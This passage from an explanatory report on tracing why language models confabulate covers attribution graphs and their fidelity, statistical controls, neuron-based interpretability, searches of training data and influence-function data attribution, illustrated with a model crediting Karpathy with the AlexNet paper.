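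The prompts were also not a random sample of the model's errors, so a quarter can't be taken as the chance that a graph will explain a randomly chosen confabulation. That chance could well be lower, because many confabulations concern obscure people and facts, and even 30 million features are too few to cover every concept the model represents. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. Other groups can therefore build such graphs, but that doesn't show how often a graph explains an error.

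### How closely does the graph match the model?

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, in which a transcoder replaces the MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues measured the transcoder's normalised error. It was about 11.5% for the largest transcoder on their 18-layer test model, with an average of 88 features per token, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 235 features per token.

A path traced back to an error node, which fills in this missing part, ends there without an explanation. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took the absolute size of each connection and rescaled the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. If the matrix $A$ holds the results, $A^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is then

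$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from somewhere other than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because the gaps compound with each step. If each step accounts for 80% of its input, two steps account for 64% and three for 51%.

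Heavier pruning lowers completeness. One graph scored 0.87 with 236 nodes but 0.70 with 55. The method fails entirely on some prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software, but the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

A transcoder with no error could still reach the right output by different steps from the model's. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a long chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that repeatedly reinforced one another. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the Copenhagen features to a single early step. The resulting graph is simpler, but less accurate if the model itself uses the longer chain.

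They tested for such differences by making the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew with each layer, especially in the size of the effects, and larger transcoders did slightly worse. The graphs were better at ranking features by importance. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first changed the second.

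A graph is reasonably useful for choosing which features to test, but unreliable for predicting what will happen many layers after a change. Much of the evidence in the Karpathy case therefore comes from the refusal that Lindsey and colleagues produced in the original model, and the arrows between features deserve less confidence.

Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, that the usual measures understate how much substitution harms a model. Inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer typically reduced a model's ability to predict text to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute lowered a model's loss (its average penalty for poor predictions) by 0.2, an autoencoder that raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 would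 cancel the benefit of a tenfold increase, even though it might seem accurate.

Leo Gao broadly agreed in a reply, but proposed also judging autoencoders by how well people can explain when their features are active. Neel Nanda thought the claim seemed true but said the right curve for converting loss into compute is hard to find. The estimate concerns autoencoders from 2024, and attribution graphs avoid the loss in performance by adding error nodes. Still, it suggests how much of a model's ability may lie in the part nobody has interpreted. That part presumably holds a disproportionate share of the model's knowledge of rare facts, which would make confabulations harder to trace.

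### Why the model looked there

The original graphs also don't show why attention heads attend to particular words. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this word to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model took that word rather than another. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model recognised the right option.

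Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is

$$s=x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that needs information, $x_k$ is the stream at a position the head could take it from, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for that head. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each stream as a sum of features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

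$$s=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,(d_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_j)+\text{terms for constants and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activities of features at the two positions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their directions. Each term measures how much one pair of features raised or lowered the head's attention to that position. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph, which helps identify the heads worth examining.

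In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only in the calculation of attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the attention heads attended to the option 1945 because of a "correct answer" feature on it. The researchers confirmed the feature's role by weakening it on that option and strengthening it on a wrong one.

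For a wrong multiple-choice answer, this method could show whether the "correct answer" feature was active on the wrong option or whether the heads did not use it. It would also be the natural way to follow up on the arithmetic error Sandoval studied, where the prompt's labels seem to change what layer 10 attends to.

But the method explains only the score at each position, and the softmax makes the attention each position gets depend on the scores of the others. A head may attend to the wrong word because something lowered the score of the right one, and researchers still have to find such effects by hand. The method also lacks an advantage of transcoders. It uses autoencoders on the residual stream, so contributions through the MLP layers are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the exact prompt.

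### The refusal that did not happen

An attribution graph normally shows only active features, but a confabulation can depend on a feature being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "can't answer" features. When a familiar name suppresses these features, the graph leaves them out and so doesn't show why the model did not decline to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found these features by pairing questions about known and unknown names and focusing on features active for at least one question in each pair. They could then add the silent features to the graph and see what had suppressed them. This works if the researcher already suspects that the model should have declined to answer. If the model should have remembered a different paper, the relevant silent features could be any of the 30 million.

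Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones then become active. This could find a refusal blocked by a single feature, but might miss one blocked by several, since the others would still suppress it.

### Changes that are too large, and parts that compensate

Several choices in these experiments make it easier to get a positive result. Ameisen and colleagues make large changes to whole groups of features, and they usually try each change at different layers and use the layer with the largest effect. Some of this is reasonable, because a feature probably captures only part of a signal, and removing it leaves the rest in place. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups and labels before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

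Even so, changing features strongly may have effects that their normal values do not, as Che and Li's results suggest. Random groups of features would be a useful comparison if the researchers changed them just as strongly and also searched for their best layer. If many random groups made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse the Karpathy question, the original result would be much weaker evidence.

Compensation between attention heads causes the opposite problem. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to change the model's answer to the Aunt Sally prompt. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts attending to it, which is called the hydra effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many.

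Suppose one attention head adds 2 to the score of the false answer. If a researcher ablates it and a backup head compensates by adding 1.5, the score falls by only 0.5. Freezing the other heads during the ablation would reveal the full drop of 2. The drop of 0.5 is useful for predicting whether removing the head would prevent the error, while the drop of 2 is useful for explaining how the error arose on that run. A researcher who finds a small effect and doesn't check for compensation may therefore dismiss a component that contributed most to the error.

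### Would a random network give the same explanation?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The scanner measured so many places that some matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar demonstration for language models. The researchers gave BERT, an older language model, random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether patterns in its internal activity correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Without a correction for the number of tests, many correlations looked significant. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment with some success.

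The probe succeeds because even a random network gives different words different vectors, from which the probe can learn that a word like "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. Correcting for multiple tests would remove most of the false correlations but not this result, because the vectors do contain the information. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the network computes sentiment. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and circuit-finding methods produced explanations of random networks.

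The proposed control is to run the whole analysis again on networks that lack the mechanism. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $m$ is the number that score at least as well as the real one, a standard test gives

$$p=\frac{m+1}{B+1}$$

When a result is compared with results from 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. For probes, this kind of test eliminated some false discoveries and greatly reduced the size of other effects. Researchers can also randomise one block of the network, shuffle the labels, or randomly rotate the residual stream. Several of these controls need no retraining and take at most one run of the model per input.

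A control network with random weights would be a good test of a probe for familiar names, because it might also separate them from unfamiliar names by spelling. It would be less informative about the Karpathy intervention, because it wouldn't name AlexNet in the first place. Random changes to the trained model are a better control for that intervention.

### When several circuits fit

Even with perfect measurements, two different explanations may fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation $e$ as a simpler model that predicts the answers to a set of questions, such as what the output would be if someone ablated a certain head. Its average error is

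$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{true answer to }q,\ \text{answer predicted by }e)\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the questions cannot determine which one is right. Statisticians call this non-identifiability.

Such a tie can easily arise when a false answer is overdetermined, meaning that either of two paths in the model is enough to produce it. A common test of a circuit removes everything outside it and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. Each path passes this test on its own. Each may also be as small as possible, so choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help decide between them.

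The paper cites exhaustive studies of tiny networks that found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even when they considered only circuits that were accurate and minimal. It recommends asking more varied questions, especially through targeted interventions, and reporting every explanation that still fits the results.

Some researchers believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that the task is to find it. The paper argues that they still need evidence that rules out the alternatives. Others judge an explanation by whether it is useful, but a method can appear useful by chance if nobody compares it with a control. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which is how Lindsey and colleagues describe their graphs. Its criticism therefore applies mainly to the interventions meant to confirm those hypotheses.

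How much this matters for large language models is uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths in almost every prompt, but parallel paths need not be redundant. In the Michael Jordan example, suppressing either path greatly changed the score for "basketball", so neither was enough on its own. For the Karpathy error, no one has run a test that could distinguish between the rival explanations of why the model named AlexNet.

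### Could researchers read the neurons instead?

Much of the fidelity problem comes from replacing parts of the model. If people could understand individual neurons, they could trace an error through the original MLP layers, with no transcoder and no error nodes. Most researchers had given up on this because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, a project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

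In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up too early. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the numbers depend on where one draws the line between one job and two, and on how much weak activity one counts.

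Goodfire published more detailed measurements in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activity in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of what each neuron does. Given the description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so the researchers also ran a harder test, in which they simulated the neuron's activity from its description. Using the simulation in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

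On the invented curve used above for Bushnaq's argument, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.0 would be like losing about half the training compute, which is much better than losing nine-tenths but not negligible.

The figure also leaves out part of the model, as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is active for every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it intact. Counting its neurons, the same procedure keeps about 18% of active neurons instead of 7.8%. (If one ranks all the neurons together, 12% are enough for the same loss.)

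inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
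| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

A person can't read 286,000 neurons to explain one word. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used only 235 features per token, although the two figures come from different models and allow for different kinds of error. Explaining a single answer should take far fewer neurons than preserving everything the model does, and inneratom-ai credits earlier work by Transluce with showing that small circuits of neurons can be faithful.

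The LessWrong user testingthewaters points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) that nobody knows whether the findings carry over to the leading companies' closed models, though some probably do. The post also stresses that interpretability was originally meant to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may be less reliable on the prompts where a model confabulates.

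*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that explanations of AlexNet based on its neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions in which a network's activity varies most. AlexNet is the image-recognition network in the paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed to Karpathy. The result may not apply to current language models, because AlexNet dates from 2012 and Cammarata found that changes in architecture made the neurons of another early image network much easier to interpret.

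The most relevant work for false claims is Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap also found that models recall facts through several paths at once. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So if ablating one neuron leaves a false answer unchanged, that neuron may still be part of the cause. A researcher would need to find the related neurons and ablate them together. Shone and Dunlap studied how models recall true facts. A false association learned in training might be stored in the same way, but a guess might not be.

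In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. Reading neurons would not explain why an attention head attended to a particular word, or show which inactive neurons should have been active.

In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron did not mention John. If the model wrongly answered "John" to some other question, this neuron might account for the word, but a researcher would have to look at what activated it to learn which association the model had used.

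## Did the false claim appear in the training data?

No internal explanation of the Karpathy error shows how the model came to connect Karpathy with AlexNet. The most direct way to find out would be to search the training text for a page that credits Karpathy with the paper. Anthropic does not publish Claude 3.5 Haiku's training text, so researchers have developed this kind of search mainly on OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training text is public.

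### Matching the model's exact words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds stretches of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training text. The tool searches the entire training text while the user waits. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The search is fast because it uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every starting point in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that runs from that point to the end. To find the longest match beginning at a given word of the answer, the program looks up where the answer from that word onward would fall in this order. The longest match is always at one of the two entries next to that position, so the program needs only one lookup for each word of the answer.

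The program then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. To pick out distinctive matches, it multiplies the training-text frequencies of each match's tokens and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search score. Finding the matches and documents took 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

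In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training text, and a user could open the original web page to judge whether it was reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but the model might have written them without that page, because many other pages contain them or because they are an obvious way to finish the sentence.

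A match can also contain only part of a claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies the method to a short biography of Celine Dion. One match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988", and another begins "Eurovision Song Contest with the song". The claim that she won the contest in 1988 is split between them. If the model had written the wrong year, both parts might still have matched text in the training data.

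Exact matching can also miss the true source if the model changes a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points lower than the other method's. Each changed name broke the match, leaving short fragments that occur in many programs.

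For the Karpathy error, a search for the title of the AlexNet paper would match many pages, nearly all of them correct. The false part of the answer is the connection between the title and Karpathy, which a page could state in different words from the model's.

### Right fact, false fact or neither?

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched for the facts themselves. They collected about 150,000 answers from 14 models, broke them into separate claims and checked each claim automatically. For some of the false ones, they then searched a large body of training text and sorted the errors into three types:

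- Type A: the text contained the correct fact.
- Type B: the text contained the false one, or a statement that became false out of context.
- Type C: the text contained neither.

An error can belong to both of the first two types. For example, the training text may include both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy theories that he was born in Kenya.

| Task | Errors examined | What the researchers found |
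| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing Python code | 25 to 73 invented package names per model | 38% to 72% of the names were in the text |
| Naming a US senator's university | 500 | For the Llama models, the correct university was usually in the text |
| Describing a meeting between people who never lived at the same time | 100 for each of three models | The two names seldom appeared in the same document |
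| Simplifying a passage | 49 with a term that could be checked | 65% of the terms were in the text |
| Summarising an article | 100 | 83% misread the article itself, and 17% added an outside fact |

The percentages aren't comparable because the tests differed. For an invented meeting, a document counted as a possible source if it contained the two names. For a senator, the wrong university had to appear with the senator's name, and some of ten sampled documents had to support the false claim.

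The results for code show how a model can get a false claim from a correct document. Ravichander and colleagues looked up five invented packages for each model. Some were private modules that worked only inside one project, and others were functions within a larger package, outdated packages or parts of programs in another language. The original code was presumably correct, and the error arose when the model treated the name as a package that anyone could install. Some of the invented names are very common strings, such as "container" and "my_class", so finding them in the text is weak evidence that the model learned them there.

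Only OLMo's developers had disclosed their training data, so the researchers searched C4, a public collection of web pages, in place of the Llama models' data, and OpenWebText in place of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. The correct university for a senator may have been in C4 but not in a given Llama model's training data.

The three types are still useful for deciding what to investigate next. If the correct fact was in the training data, one would first check whether it was too rare to learn well, then look for a distracting word in the prompt or a failure of recall. If the falsehood was present, one could test the effect of removing the documents that contain it. If neither was present, one has to explain why the model guessed and what made this guess plausible.

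However, a search of the training data can miss a fact that the model did encounter. Ravichander and colleagues point out that the text may imply a fact without stating it. The fact may even be in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment on this, in which researchers delete facts from the Persian text used to train a model that has already learned from English.

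### Do shared words predict what a model learns?

When a fact has no fixed wording, researchers often search by keyword. BM25 gives a document $D$ the following score for a query $Q$:

$$\text{BM25}(D,Q)=\sum_{q\in Q}\text{IDF}(q)\,\frac{f(q,D)\,(k+1)}{f(q,D)+k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(q,D)$ is how often the word $q$ occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length and $L$ is the average length. $\text{IDF}(q)$ is a weight that is larger for rarer words, so "Karpathy" counts for much more than "paper". The constants $k$ and $b$ control how much repetition and length matter. With $k=1.5$ and a document of average length, a word that occurs once contributes its weight, and one that occurs ten times contributes only about 2.2 times its weight.

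BM25 ignores word order and how the words relate to one another, so a page stating that Karpathy wrote the AlexNet paper would score about the same as one stating that he did not.

A simpler measure is how often two names occur together. *LMEnt* (2025) compared several predictors of whether a model could answer questions about a person or thing. The best predictor was the number of training passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer. It did better than the subject's popularity on Wikipedia, which researchers had often used.

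This is only a correlation. Subjects that often appear with the answer also tend to appear more often in general, and in more kinds of text. Testing whether the shared passages themselves matter requires changing them and retraining the model.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this with two OLMo 2 models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. OLMo's developers release checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training, along with the order of its training text. The researchers looked for facts that a model first got right at one checkpoint and kept getting right afterwards. They went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced every document mentioning both halves of such a fact (for example, "France" and "Paris") in the next stretch of text, and repeated that stretch of training.

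Accuracy on these facts fell, while accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the shared documents were part of the cause. But accuracy on these facts was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than the models would have scored by always choosing the most common answer for that type of fact. The models learned many of the facts even though no document in that stretch mentioned both halves.

Replacing every document that mentioned either half of a fact did stop the models from learning the facts, but this required changing 17% to 44% of the text instead of 0.5% to 4.7%. The models may have combined information from several documents. They may also have nearly learned the facts from earlier text, which the researchers left unchanged. The experiment therefore does not show that a model can learn a fact without ever seeing its two halves together.

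Nadkarni and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions, which often have no pair of names to search for. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents that scored highest against the question and its correct answer. They did this once using scores from BM25 and once using scores from DPR (Dense Passage Retriever), which compares texts using vectors meant to capture their meaning. The table gives the percentage of the selected questions that the retrained models answered correctly.

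| Questions and model | Nothing replaced | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced | Always choosing the most common option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (57 subjects), 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA (science), 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| SciQ (science), 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
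| SciQ, 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

The cruder keyword method found more important documents in every case, but the model usually kept most of the knowledge after they were removed. Many of the chosen documents did not contain the answer. GPT-5 judged samples of the top matches for each method and set of questions, and the share with enough information to answer ranged from 10% to 61%. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from removing text that covered the same topic but didn't state the fact.

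All these experiments concern true facts early in training. A model presumably learns a repeated falsehood in much the same way, so a search could find pages that state the falsehood and still miss much of the text the model learned it from.

### When the source is not the cause

A source of a claim is a document that states or supports it. A cause is a document without which the model would have been less likely to make the claim. One document can be both, but a source may not be a cause if the model would have learned the falsehood anyway from other copies, and a document may make the falsehood more likely without stating it.

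Early benchmarks for tracing facts did not clearly separate the training examples that cause a model to produce a fact from those that express the fact. *TRAK* (2023) describes one such benchmark, FTRACE, in which researchers fine-tune a model on short texts and find facts that it can supply only afterwards. The stated aim is to identify the examples that cause the model to produce each fact, but a method gets credit for finding the examples that express it. This gives keyword search a big advantage, because a text that expresses a fact usually shares words with the question about it.

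*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025) compared BM25 with methods that use gradients to estimate how each training example affected the answer. On FTRACE with Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 placed 87% of the supporting examples among its top 50 results, while LESS, a gradient method, placed only 4% there. The researchers then retrained the model without each method's top ten examples. The model got 39% of the facts right without BM25's examples and 29% without those chosen by LESS. LESS therefore seemed better at finding the examples that caused the model's answers, even though it was much worse at finding the ones that supported them. The two smaller models showed the same pattern.

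They also designed a test that makes keyword matching less useful, because the training examples to be found are about different subjects from the question. They chose 20 common answers, such as "Microsoft" and "Italy", and replaced each with a wrong one, such as "Google" or "Canada", in half the training examples that had it. In one altered example, caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, came from Canada. The models then made similar mistakes on questions they had not been trained on. Asked where Pietro Ferrero's life ended, one answered "Canada" instead of "Italy". The task was to find the altered examples behind such answers.

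| Share of the relevant examples among the top 50 | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTRACE, BM25 | 78% | 86% | 87% |
| FTRACE, best gradient method | 23% | 17% | 26% |
| Swapped answers, BM25 | 31% | 24% | 31% |
| Swapped answers, best gradient method | 50% | 58% | 63% |

The ranking of the methods reversed, which suggests that BM25's success on FTRACE came largely from shared words. Comparing the model's internal activity on the question with its activity on each example also worked well, without using gradients. With the largest model, this method found 62.5% of the relevant examples, almost the same share as the best gradient method.

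Removing the top ten examples for each answer again supported the gradient methods. Jiao and colleagues started with questions on which the model gave the swapped answer every time. When they removed the examples chosen by one gradient method and retrained Llama 3.1 8B, it gave the swapped answer 1% of the time, compared with 27% when they removed BM25's choices. They do not report results for removing ten random examples. Some of these errors might have disappeared in any new training run, so the gap between the methods is better evidence than either drop alone.

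In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) made shared words a weaker clue in other ways. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, and further trained nine models on them. No model could already know these facts, so a correct answer must depend on the new text. They also wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject and much of its wording but remove or change the facts needed to answer the questions.

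The researchers then asked the models about the articles, directly or in disguised forms. The table shows how often a valid source was among the top ten results, averaged over the nine models. The baseline is the best of eleven ordinary search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question. The trained ranker learned from examples of answers paired with their sources.

| Form of the question | Best ordinary search | Trained ranker |
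| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced with unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Set inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |

A method that looks adequate on direct questions can therefore fail on almost nine in ten indirect ones. Part of this decline may occur because a model that misunderstands an indirect question may not use the article. The ranker also needs answers whose sources are already known, which are easy to get with invented articles but not with an ordinary training set.

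The test still measures sources rather than causes, and Li and colleagues warn that ranking a document highly is not a "definitive causal claim" about why the model gave an answer. The distinction matters for false answers because the models' training text seems to have included the anti-documents. An altered fact in one of them could therefore cause a wrong answer, yet the scoring always counts an anti-document as the wrong source.

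### Finding evidence against a claim

Some work described as tracing hallucinations does not search the training data. *HART* (Liang and Wang, 2026) starts with a false passage in a model's answer and looks for evidence about it in 34,943 documents from Wikipedia and official websites. The top result was suitable evidence 80% of the time for false passages from a Qwen model and 75% of the time for those from a Mistral model. With BM25, a standard keyword-search method, the figure was about 10%.

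The evidence that HART retrieves is useful for correcting an answer. If a model credits Karpathy with the AlexNet paper, a system like HART might return a page that lists the real authors. But that page would be just as relevant if the model had never been exposed to it, so finding it doesn't show why the model made the mistake. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tracing an answer to training data from tracing it to outside text supplied with the prompt. HART's evidence may not have reached the model in either way.

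HART also labels each error with a mechanism, such as "entity mismatch" or "reasoning failure". A classifier assigns the label from the wording of the false passage and its surroundings, without examining the model's computation. It was correct for 83% of passages in a validation set. However, about 84% of all errors had the same label, "fabrication heuristic", so a classifier that always chose that label would probably have done about as well.

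### A false claim made of true documents

Errors that a model assembles from true statements are the hardest to trace by search. The false claim that Kim Jong Un is a North Korean singer is probably one example. In the experiment with swapped answers, a search could at least find altered examples, even though none was about Ferrero's death. A model trained only on true documents can make a similar mistake, and then no document contains the error.

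The Karpathy error may be of this kind. Pages that mention both Karpathy and AlexNet are presumably common, because Karpathy has taught and written about image recognition. A keyword search would return course notes, interviews and lists of references, most of them accurate. Any of these might have slightly strengthened the model's association between the two names, and removing one from the training data would probably have almost no effect on the model's answer.

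Removing every page that mentions Karpathy would very likely prevent the error, but it would also make the name unfamiliar. The model would then probably decline to answer, as it did for Josh Batson, and the experiment would not show where the idea of AlexNet came from. Removing only the pages that connect Karpathy with image recognition would be more informative, as long as enough other pages remained to keep the name familiar. If the retrained model still answered but named a paper from another field, the removed pages would together explain the choice of AlexNet, even if none of them contained the false claim.

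## Which training examples made the model say it?

Deleting pages about Karpathy and retraining the model would be the most direct way to find out which ones led to the AlexNet answer, but repeating this for millions of pages would take too much computation. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, by using the trained model's gradients to predict how an output would change if a training example had counted for slightly less. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

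### From one missing document to a formula

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula from the leave-one-out effect. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on a training example $z$, which is the penalty for predicting its text badly when the model's parameters are $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that give the lowest average loss over all $n$ examples. Now give one example a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

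$$\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

When $\epsilon=0$, nothing changes. When $\epsilon=-1/n$, the extra term cancels the example's share of the average, which has the same effect as deleting the example. Treating deletion as a change in weight lets us use calculus, because the weight can vary smoothly.

At the lowest point of the loss, the slope is zero in every direction:

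$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient, a list of slopes with one for each parameter. If $\epsilon$ changes a little, the parameters have to shift to keep the total at zero. Differentiating the equation at $\epsilon=0$ gives the size of this shift:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

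The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which measure how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves.

The last step is to go from the parameters to the output. Let $f(\theta)$ be the quantity we want to explain, such as the log-probability of a false answer. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

$$I(z)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

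A positive $I(z)$ means that the example made the answer more likely, and deleting the example would change $f$ by about $-I(z)/n$.

The training gradient $\nabla L$ determines which way the example pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian adjusts this push for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains them. The push moves a parameter much less when changing it would worsen many other predictions, because the loss curves steeply in that direction. The query gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much the answer depends on each parameter. A single document should therefore matter most for obscure facts, because few other documents constrain the parameters involved.

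### A birth year that no document states

Suppose a toy model has one parameter, $\theta$, which is its answer to a question about an obscure person's year of birth. Three training documents give the year as 1950 and one gives it as 1970. The loss on each document is the squared error $(\theta-y)^2$, where $y$ is the year it gives. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so the trained model answers 1955, a year that no document gives.

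The gradient for the 1970 document is $2(1955-1970)=-30$. The Hessian is 2, and the query gradient is 1 because the parameter is the answer. The influence is therefore $-1\times\tfrac12\times(-30)=15$, and deleting the document should change the answer by $-15/4=-3.75$ years. For each 1950 document, the gradient is 10 and the influence is −5, so deleting one should change the answer by +1.25 years.

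| Removed | New answer | True change | Influence estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 1970 document | 1950 | −5 | −3.75 |
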